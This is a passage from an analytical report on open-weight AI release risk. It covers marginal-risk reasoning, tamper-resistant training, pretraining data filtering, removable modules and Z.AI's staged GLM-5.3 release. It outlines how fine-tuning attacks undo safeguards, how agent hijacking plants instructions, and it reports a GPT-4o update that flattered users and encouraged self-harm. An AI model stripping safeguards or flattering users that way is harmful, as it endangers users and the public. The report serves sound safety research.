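OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified publication partly by comparing their models with what people could already download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had explained this reasoning in detail in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They assess marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Sayash Kapoor, one of the paper's 25 authors from universities, companies and nonprofits, also co-wrote the essay arguing that safety is not a property of a model.

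They propose assessing it in six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes how much of that risk already exists, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain.

The steps can lead to very different answers for different harms. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues considered the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They considered it substantial for fake intimate images, because open-weight models had made it much easier to produce images of a particular person and good defences were hard to find. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined skipped or only partly completed some of the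 steps. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but they couldn't by themselves show that open-weight models had increased it.

The choice of comparison can decide how risky a release appears. Publishing a model's weights adds little risk if users can easily get past the guardrails on an equally capable closed model, but a lot if those guardrails hold. Better guardrails on closed models therefore raise the marginal risk of open ones when the closed model is the baseline. Thinking Machines avoided this effect by comparing Inkling with existing open-weight models. OpenAI used both kinds of comparison.

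Conclusions about marginal risk also go out of date. The 2024 judgement about software flaws depended on two assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Claude Mythos Preview gave good reason to re-examine the second. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that DeepSeek-R1's stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if someone can still jailbreak it, and that further fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards. It argues that a comparison on the day of release can't settle how much harm will follow.

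Even so, the argument corrects a real error, which is judging a model's answers without checking whether the same information is already available. A tester may be alarmed when a model explains how a virus spreads, but if any library has the same explanation, withholding the model protects nobody and deprives honest users of it.

### Ten releases that all pass

The argument is weaker over a series of releases, because small increases add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open-weight model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of dangerous biological skill, and developers agree that a new model may score up to 3 points more than the best existing one. If ten developers then release models in turn, each 2 points better than the last, every release follows the rule, but the best score rises to 60.

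| Release | Score | Rise over the previous best | Marginal test: at most 3 points | Fixed limit: at most 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| 7 | 54 | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| 8 | 56 | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| 10 | 60 | 2 | Pass | Fail |

All ten models pass the marginal test, yet the last is 20 points above the starting point. In general, if *n* releases each add at most *ε*, together they can add as much as *n × ε*, so a limit on each release does not limit the total.

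Measurement error makes the problem worse. The margins of error in some of OpenAI's tests were several points wide. With margins like that, no developer in the example could reliably tell that its model was more dangerous than the one before, so each could honestly report that it had found no added risk.

Wallace and colleagues anticipated this and advised developers to consider absolute risk too. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss through its High threshold, which works like the fixed limit of 55, although outsiders don't know where OpenAI set it. Thinking Machines relied mainly on the marginal comparison. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. But it named no level of danger at which it would refuse to publish a model regardless of what others had released.

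The baseline has moved since 2025. In November, Thinking Machines introduced Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31 on an index of general ability, 18 points more than Inkling-Small, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Developers also use open-weight models to build new ones. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. Developers have not published comparable scores for all these models, so it is harder to establish how far dangerous ability has risen along with general ability.

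A defender of the marginal-risk argument could reply that the eighth developer is not responsible for the seven releases before it. Holding its model back would spare the world 2 points of danger, not 16, and would lose whatever good the model might do. This is correct for a single company deciding alone, but ten companies that all reason this way raise the danger by 20 points, which perhaps none of them would have chosen. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't make developers coordinate, and they did not design it as a complete rule for release decisions, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks. The baseline also includes models whose developers may have done no worst-case testing, so the least careful company can loosen the standard for everyone else.

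Another reply is that defences improve too. A score of 60 may be less dangerous in a world where companies patch their software within hours and every DNA supplier screens its orders. Thinking Machines makes this argument when it says a model held back today could become safe to publish later, but it also says it hasn't yet worked out how to measure whether society is ready. In its assessment of Inkling, the company notes that defenders already face models at least as strong, but this doesn't show that the defenders are coping.

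### What no test before release can settle

A worst-case test can't prove that a model is safe to publish, because the testers' best score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Casper and colleagues argue that the model could be capable of much more, since fine-tuning results depend heavily on the data and settings, researchers have barely studied some other ways of altering a model, and modest extra training has sometimes produced abilities well beyond those a developer advertised. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was limited and their tools were simple.

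METR describes a case that the gpt-oss study left out. A biotechnology company might retrain the model extensively for honest research and then publish the result. An attacker could start from that model without paying for the retraining. The budget *B* in the formula would then have to include spending by everyone who ever improves the model, not just the attacker. The published weights also stay available, and the same budget will probably buy more each year as training methods and data improve.

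The best answer to this objection is that OpenAI's testers were better equipped than nearly any attacker. They knew the model, used the company's most effective training methods and assumed a large budget. They also tried several other ways to improve its hacking, and none added more than four percentage points. A result like this is useful if the developer leaves a wide margin below its threshold. In 2025 the margin was wide in hacking but much thinner in biology, because the altered gpt-oss came close to o3, which was itself close to the High threshold.

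A thin margin is harder to accept when nobody can reverse the decision. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month, with an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o. When outside testers found that the update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss. A developer can correct a mistaken delay by publishing later, but it can't take back published weights, so doubtful results should count more heavily against releasing an open-weight model than a closed one.

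Delaying a release also has drawbacks. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. That is a good reason to have open-weight models, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable one quickly, since much of the same research can be done on a less dangerous model.

Thinking Machines has since become more cautious. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a staged release, in which customers could at first use the new model only through the company's own service. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing. This order is better than publishing first and explaining the tests afterwards, but because the publication date had already been announced, the testers had little time to find a serious problem and the company had little time to investigate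 it.

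## Building guardrails into the weights: tamper-resistant training and Deep Ignorance

Worst-case tests, such as OpenAI's, estimate how dangerous a model someone could make from published weights. Some researchers are trying to make that worst case less dangerous by changing the weights before release. One main approach is to train a finished model so that later fine-tuning fails to bring out its dangerous abilities. The other is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never gains those abilities.

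Neither method can make a model permanently safe. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards too slow or expensive for most attackers.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Unlearning means training a finished model further to remove particular knowledge. One well-known method, RMU, pushes the model's activations towards a random pattern when it processes text on the unwanted subject and keeps them nearly unchanged on other text. The model then does little better than chance on questions about that subject, but fine-tuning restores most of the knowledge.

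Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed training the model against the attack itself. In addition to their technical reason, they argue that tort law obliges AI developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a company whose model is easy to turn into a weapon could be liable.

Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the developer plays the attacker and fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, each of which is one small update of the weights. In the outer loop, the developer adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have worked less well. The procedure looks for weights *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

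*λ₁ × (average over attacks a of L_attack(a(θ))) + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)*

Here *a(θ)* stands for the weights after simulated attack *a*. *L_attack* is small if the attacked copy is still bad at the dangerous subject, and *L_keep* is small if the original is still good at everything else. The constants *λ₁* and *λ₂* set how much each term counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues made the attack term count four times as much as the other.

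The term for ordinary ability has two parts:

*L_keep(θ) = prediction error on ordinary text + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²*

In this formula, *h* denotes the list of activations on ordinary text and *θ₀* the weights at the start of the procedure. The squared distance penalises changes in how the model processes ordinary text.

To adjust the original weights, the developer needs to know how a small change in them would alter the copy after 64 steps of fine-tuning. Calculating this exactly may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as adding a fixed shift to the weights, *a(θ) = θ + δ*. The developer works out which change would make the attacked copy worse at the dangerous subject and applies that change to the original. The developer repeats this process 750 times, with attacks that use different kinds of text.

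*L_attack* was hard to get right. Earlier work had rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. The error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack but then fell, so an attacker could succeed by continuing. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its predictions evenly over the possible next words, as a model with no information about the answer would. With this change, the defense eventually lasted for the whole simulated attack.

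The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, using up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks. They used questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is close to what a weapons-maker would need but fairly harmless in itself. Random guessing would get about 25% of the answers right.

| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Score on other subjects, without and with TAR |
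|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

On these figures, TAR did far better than unlearning, although it lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model with TAR, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model. TAR also lowered a score for conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3.

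### What happened when other people attacked it

TAR's protection proved much weaker when other researchers tested it. *Deep Ignorance* cites two studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and left the model less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that TAR and another defence, SEAM, are vulnerable to simple attacks.

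This failure comes partly from the formula. TAR lowers the average success of the attacks its developer thought to simulate, but a real attacker needs only one that works and can keep looking for it after downloading the weights. An average can hide such an attack. To use invented numbers, the 35.2% average in biology could come from 23 attacks that left the model at 30.6% and three that restored it to the full 70.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that TAR held up less well against some kinds of fine-tuning it had not trained against. They expected to be able to patch such gaps, but a patch would protect only later releases.

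TAR is also vulnerable because it starts from a model that has already learned the dangerous material and doesn't remove that knowledge, so an attacker only has to recover it.

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *TAMPERBENCH*. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, running 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack to find the most damaging settings. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. A separate grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (compliant, specific and convincing).

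Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences that other researchers had already added, including TAR and CRL. CRL trains the model to process harmful requests differently from harmless ones.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | General knowledge before any attack | Harmfulness after the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
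| No added defence | About 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL | About 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | About 0.18 | 0.76 |

Of these, only TAR made much difference to the worst case, and it cut the model's general knowledge score by more than half. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues measured refusals, where the 2024 paper also found only a small gain from TAR, so their result fits that paper better than it first seems to.

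They also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models where the comparison is clearest. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general knowledge and still left them harmful after an attack. A few trials on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters suggest that size offers no protection.

The defences did better when Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data, and tuned the defences against it. One defence, Booster, cut harmfulness on the model Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model can impose limits like these on its customers, so these defences may be useful there.

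*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method in which the developer trains a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden material, finds where the copy has changed, and then trains the original with an extra penalty at those places. Much like TAR, the method uses a simulated attack to prepare for a real one, and experience with TAR shows that it should be judged by attacks its designers did not choose.

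### Leaving the material out

If the problem is that the knowledge is still in the weights, the obvious remedy is to leave it out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from the data, trained models from scratch on the rest, and then attacked the models.

Deep Ignorance uses a two-stage filter to screen hundreds of millions of documents with little computation. The first stage checks each document against a list of technical terms that a language model drew up from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass without further review, as about 91.6% of the main training data did. In the second stage, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents reads the rest and estimates how likely each one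 is to be dangerous. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold. The second stage is meant to avoid discarding harmless papers that happen to mention pathogens.

The researchers used the stages differently in two filtered models:

| Model | Main training (500 billion tokens) | Final phase (50 billion tokens, richer in specialist text) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | List of terms only; 8.42% of documents removed | List of terms only; 9.36% removed |
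| Weak filter | List of terms only; 8.42% removed | List of terms, then classifier; 4.96% removed |

Both models have 6.9 billion parameters, as does an unfiltered model the researchers trained for comparison. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training and took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

A developer has to choose what to filter out of the training data before training begins, without yet knowing how capable the model will be. Casper and colleagues warn that a mistake may show up only at the end of a long and expensive run. A legal duty to filter would therefore have to apply well before release. Filtering also does nothing about models that are already public.

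To measure dangerous knowledge, the researchers started from WMDP's biology questions, but someone could score 46% on these by always picking the longest answer. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material. The researchers saw no loss from filtering on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

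Once the attacks began, the filtered models outperformed those with safeguards added after training. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the text the filter was meant to exclude, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the other models withstood.

In absolute terms, this is little work. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and the researchers concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more for very little money. They expect getting the data to be harder. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably require experts who are harder to find. But the researchers don't know how good such a collection would have to be.

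The 10,000-step result also calls for some caution because the people who built the filter designed the attacks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result under attack by outsiders is several hundred. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its models, so outsiders can test them with their own attacks.

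### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Safeguards added after training change a model less deeply than its behaviour suggests. *Deep Ignorance* quotes earlier research that compares them to a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A few fine-tuning updates can weaken the wrapper and bring those abilities back all at once, including facts that the attacker's data never mentioned. If the model lacks those facts, the attacker has to find text that contains them and teach them to the model through fine-tuning.

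The best evidence for this comes from a test in which the researchers fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The model with circuit breaking quickly regained its dangerous knowledge, while the filtered models gained none. The articles can't have taught the model that knowledge, so it must have been in the weights all along. This matters for honest users too, because people often adapt open-weight models and, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes, fine-tuning on common harmless datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

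The researchers also tested whether teaching the model falsehoods would work better than leaving it ignorant. They had another AI model rewrite the dangerous papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the final phase of training. This slowed attackers slightly at best, and often made the model better at answering the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the model more familiar with the subject.

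By the same reasoning, filtering should work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for behaviour that needs no special facts, such as being abusive. Two other groups that filtered toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack afterwards. Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern across the literature, with filtering working better when it covers an entire field than when it covers a niche topic.

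That may help explain why OpenAI's partial filtering of biology text for gpt-oss brought no clear benefit, since the remaining text still gave the model plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues think the details of a filter matter a lot, but developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to compare them.

### Single words and larger models

Removing a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph throws away a lot of useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They could not afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the unwanted subject and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

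They measured the effect as a slowdown:

*slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered*

*C_filtered* is the compute used to train the filtered model, and *C_unfiltered* is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 after removing documents and more than 7,000 after removing tokens. The model trained without medical tokens scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but kept most of its knowledge of biology.

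Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters and suggested an explanation. Much of what a small model learns from a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which it can also learn from other text. A large model already knows the English, so more of what it learns from the paper is virology, and filtering out the paper leaves a larger gap in its knowledge.

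Filtering's advantage over unlearning varies a good deal between studies. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, then counted the tokens needed to teach it back. Relearning took 13 million tokens after unlearning with RMU, 85 million after filtering out biology articles, and 92 million after a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

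| Study | Subject removed | Parameters | Fine-tuning needed to restore it, compared with a safeguard added after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Biology related to threats | 6.9 billion | More than 10 times as much |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times (documents removed); 13 times (tokens removed) |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 6.5 times (biology only); 7 times (neighbouring sciences too) |

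The 1.5 figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others, because *Deep Ignorance* also removed whole documents. The studies used different subjects, models and measures of success, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Filtering worked better than unlearning in all of them, but the size of the advantage ranged from slight to vast.

Rathi and Radford also found that the fine-tuning needed to restore the missing subject, as a fraction of the compute used to train the model, shrinks as models grow. It shrinks faster for unlearning than for filtering, so filtering remains more resistant, but attackers still have a relatively easier job with larger models.

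A model can still be trained to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. This was in doubt because a model that has never seen a subject might not recognise a dangerous question about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The one trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. They think it had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

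### Modules that a developer can hold back

All these filters depend on labels, and labels are often wrong. Shilov and colleagues report that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier finds 98% of hazardous documents, and that 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If it flagged 1,000 documents, 560 of them would be harmless, and it would miss about nine hazardous ones. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in the error rate makes a good filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then loses more of its ordinary ability.

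Shilov and colleagues therefore let the model read the dangerous material but confine what it learns from it to weights they can delete. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, and text they have labelled dangerous updates only those weights. When the model trains on text they are sure is harmless, they switch the reserved weights off so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text they are unsure about updates all the weights. At the end of training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

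The method copes with missing labels because of an effect researchers call absorption. Once the reserved weights have specialised in biology, they also take up most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology articles. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the team tried to remove Spanish while leaving some of it unlabelled. Ordinary filtering failed quickly as the unlabelled share rose, while the reserved weights failed more slowly. On Wikipedia, the model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to relearn biology, as many as the strictly filtered model. Training on general knowledge took about 6% more computing.

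Roland and colleagues extended this to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stands in for a company's private code. The output of a layer is

*h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)*

where *h_in* is the layer's input, *E₁* is the large core that handles general knowledge, and *E₂* to *E_N* are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both process it. The module always learns from the paper, while the core learns from it only half the time in the main experiment. Letting the core learn more often makes the full model better at virology but leaves more virology behind when the module goes.

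Filtering would need a separate training run for every combination of subjects a developer wanted to offer. GRAM needs one run, which yields 16 combinations when it has four modules. In the main comparison, which covered five of those combinations, GRAM came close to matching filtering's results while using a fifth of the computing.

With removable modules, a developer could run the complete model on its own servers for vetted virologists and release open weights without the virology module. Anthropic didn't have this option with Fable 5, which had the same weights as Mythos 5. Roland and colleagues mention this use of modules, and Rathi and Radford propose something similar, in which the public gets a filtered model and the developer trains the missing material back in for trusted users.

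Developers would then need to guard the withheld module as closely as the weights of a closed model. The module is also small; in a model of 800 million parameters, each one had about 49 million. If one leaked, people could use it to restore the missing subject to every downloaded copy.

The idea also deserves stronger evidence than it has so far. To test whether an attacker could restore a missing module's subject, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. They measured how well the model predicts text, not what it can help someone do. When half the labels were missing, the model without the relevant modules still predicted the unwanted text as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through its training. Filtering did worse, at 85%, but a model at 60% is still far from ignorant of the subject. Roland and colleagues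 also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Two newer proposals are meant to avoid some of these drawbacks. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token. The method moves dangerous knowledge from a trained model's sub-networks into new ones that the developer can remove. Developers would not have to retrain from scratch, but the method relies on the knowledge fading from the original sub-networks, and unlearning failed because that fading was incomplete. *DETER* (2026) keeps the dangerous text and uses it during the original training for regular updates that suppress the subject. The hope is that the finished model will be harder to fine-tune on that subject than a model that never saw the text.

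### What an ignorant model can still do

Filtering information out of the training data doesn't stop a model from using it when someone supplies it in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 biology questions that are hard for a non-expert but trivial with a summary of the right paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summaries. Circuit breaking made the models bad at using such passages, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination of them stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

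The researchers reply that the model adds little, because someone who can find the right document could read it themselves. That is fair when a question has a one-line answer. It is less convincing when a modern model can search for papers, compare dozens of them and explain how they apply to a failed experiment, because finding and understanding the documents is a large part of what a novice lacks.

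A strong model might also work out what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered training data. In a harmless earlier case, OpenAI trained its 2019 language model GPT-2 on English documents with only occasional scraps of French, and users could still get basic French out of it. Filtering has so far become more effective as models grow, but Rathi and Radford warn that this could reverse once models can learn a subject from the few passages that slip through. They add that such a model would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give a classifier more to catch. This helps only if the developer hosts the model and can run a classifier on what it writes.

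The models in these experiments were all far too small for that to happen. The largest model, at 6.9 billion parameters, is about a seventeenth the size of gpt-oss-120b, and its developers stopped training it once it could answer half of WMDP's biology questions. They did not turn it into an assistant that follows instructions or uses tools. A leading developer could settle much of the uncertainty by filtering the training data for a full-sized model, attacking the model, and publishing the results.

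A larger experiment may not help with hacking. Dangerous biology depends on specialised facts in a small body of literature, but breaking into a computer draws on the same skills as repairing one, and a model learns those skills from ordinary code. Casper and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, and Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible where wanted and unwanted abilities overlap this much. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from academic papers about security, while the core learned general programming. Removing the module leaves the programming skills in place, so GRAM doesn't show that hacking ability can be separated out.

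## GLM-5.3: staged release of open weights, and the time that guardrails on closed models buy

Hacking skill is so hard to separate from ordinary programming skill that a developer publishing a strong coding model can do little about the model's hacking ability except decide who gets the model first and how long everyone else waits. In August 2026, Z.AI, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, gave its open-weight model GLM-5.3 to selected security specialists two weeks before letting anyone download it. The release also matters for closed models. If a comparable model without effective guardrails appears within months, the filters on closed models like Claude Fable 5 only delay misuse, and their value depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in that time.

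### Two weeks of restricted access

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Security partners used the model first, in controlled environments. Z.AI then widened access, including through an API, and released the weights last.

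*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.AI also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, though only the effects of that training come with the downloaded file.

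The model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares the model's hacking ability with that of its predecessor and several closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench: progress towards full exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

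GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best American models at reproducing flaws but well behind them at turning flaws into attacks. It was closer to what the public could use of those models' abilities. Fable 5's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench match those Anthropic published for Mythos 5 with its guardrails off, and when Anthropic tested Fable 5's filters on exploit writing, they flagged nearly every run.

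Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits every gain to later training. Axios reports that this training included practice on hacking tasks, though Z.AI writes in the model card that the ability developed faster than it expected. An open-weight model's scores on the day of release can therefore understate what others could train it to do. GLM-5.2 was already public, so another team with similar data, skill and computing could have started from its weights and perhaps made a model that solved three times as many exploit tasks.

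In the card, Z.AI explains in detail how it tested the model's capabilities, but gives no results for refusals, jailbreak resistance, dangerous biology or a copy trained to be as harmful as possible. It also doesn't name the security partners or report what they found, so readers can't tell whether the two weeks changed the model. OpenAI published far more about the worst case for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines at least named its outside testers and reported their general conclusions.

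### Why open weights need a lower threshold

In November, Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It adopts the danger levels of a more general framework that Concordia AI had written with Shanghai AI Lab. Yellow lines in that framework are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and red lines mark unacceptable outcomes. The new framework explains how to adjust the lines for models that anyone can download, using four factors:

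| Factor | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model and who oversees it | People can run it anywhere, and nobody can monitor every copy or withdraw it |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets the model at once |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make an attack possible | Includes abilities that attackers can bring out by fine-tuning |
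| Societal resilience | How well a society withstands and recovers from harm | Defenders get the model too, but may adapt more slowly than attackers |

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much a society can absorb. Concordia AI and Z.AI divide potential attackers into four levels, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. But a skilled team can remove the guardrails and publish the altered model, so that an ordinary user only has to download it.

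The developer of a closed model can assess the service as it will run, with filters and monitoring that reduce the danger. An open-weight model with the same test score is more dangerous because it lacks those protections and more people can improve its harmful abilities, so it should count as crossing the threshold at a lower score.

Suppose a company wants to publish a coding model. The numbers here are invented because the framework doesn't supply any. On a hacking test scored out of 100, the yellow line for a closed service is 60 and the red line is 80. The model scores 52 with its guardrails on, but a copy that the company's testers trained to be dangerous scores 58, so the company uses 58 for an open release. Nobody could monitor or recall the copies, and all four levels of attacker would have them, so the company lowers both lines by 15 points. It makes no allowance for resilience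 because many organisations still take a month to install security fixes.

These choices put the model in the yellow zone, where the framework allows only a restricted or staged release. The company gives vetted partners access for three months. The partners repair hundreds of flaws, and software companies learn to distribute fixes within days. The company decides that these better defences justify raising both lines by another 15 points.

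| How the company offers the model | Score that counts | Yellow line | Red line | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service with guardrails | 52 | 60 | 80 | Green: release |
| Weights published at once | 58 | 45 | 65 | Yellow: restrict or stage |
| Weights published after defences improve | 58 | 60 | 80 | Green: release |

A score of 68 in the first round of tests would have put the altered copy in the red zone and required the company to suspend the release. If a developer discovers only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, hosting platforms and defenders have to handle the response.

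The result depends heavily on the 15-point adjustment. A company that lowered the lines by only 1 point would have published the weights immediately, and one that lowered them by 25 would have suspended the release. The framework uses an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, which fairly reflects how little anyone can measure but gives outsiders almost nothing to check.

A developer could also count the same danger twice if it lowers the threshold because people can alter the model. Once it has tested the most dangerous copy it can make, the score already partly reflects that risk. The better reasons for lowering the threshold are risks that no test captures, such as the lack of monitoring and the better training methods attackers could use on the same weights next year.

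Another weakness is that the framework ties the amount of testing to a model's distance from the best closed models. A release well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, but by December a model that matched it was well behind the best closed models. The fixed red lines should catch such a model, provided the simplified evaluation is thorough enough to show that it crosses them.

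Concordia AI and Z.AI present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Its release followed the recommended order, but the model card doesn't show that it met the framework's other standards, which call for audits with full access to the weights and tests of a maliciously fine-tuned copy before any open release. The framework came out three months after the model, so Z.AI's next release will be a fairer test of whether the company follows it.

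### What the guardrails on Chinese models stop

Tests of Chinese open-weight models suggest that their refusal training blocks little hacking even before anyone tampers with it. When CAISI, the US government's testing body, assessed GLM-5.2 in July, it found that the model's safeguards let it help develop exploits. The safeguards also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison.

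GLM-5.2 did better in other respects. It appeared harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. CAISI's full report also covers agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. No publicly known attack succeeded, though closed American models withstood more rounds of attacks designed for the test. Resistance to hijacking protects the model's users, but it does not stop users who want to cause harm.

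GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that the model blocked some biology questions, but the two organisations used different tasks, so both results could be right.

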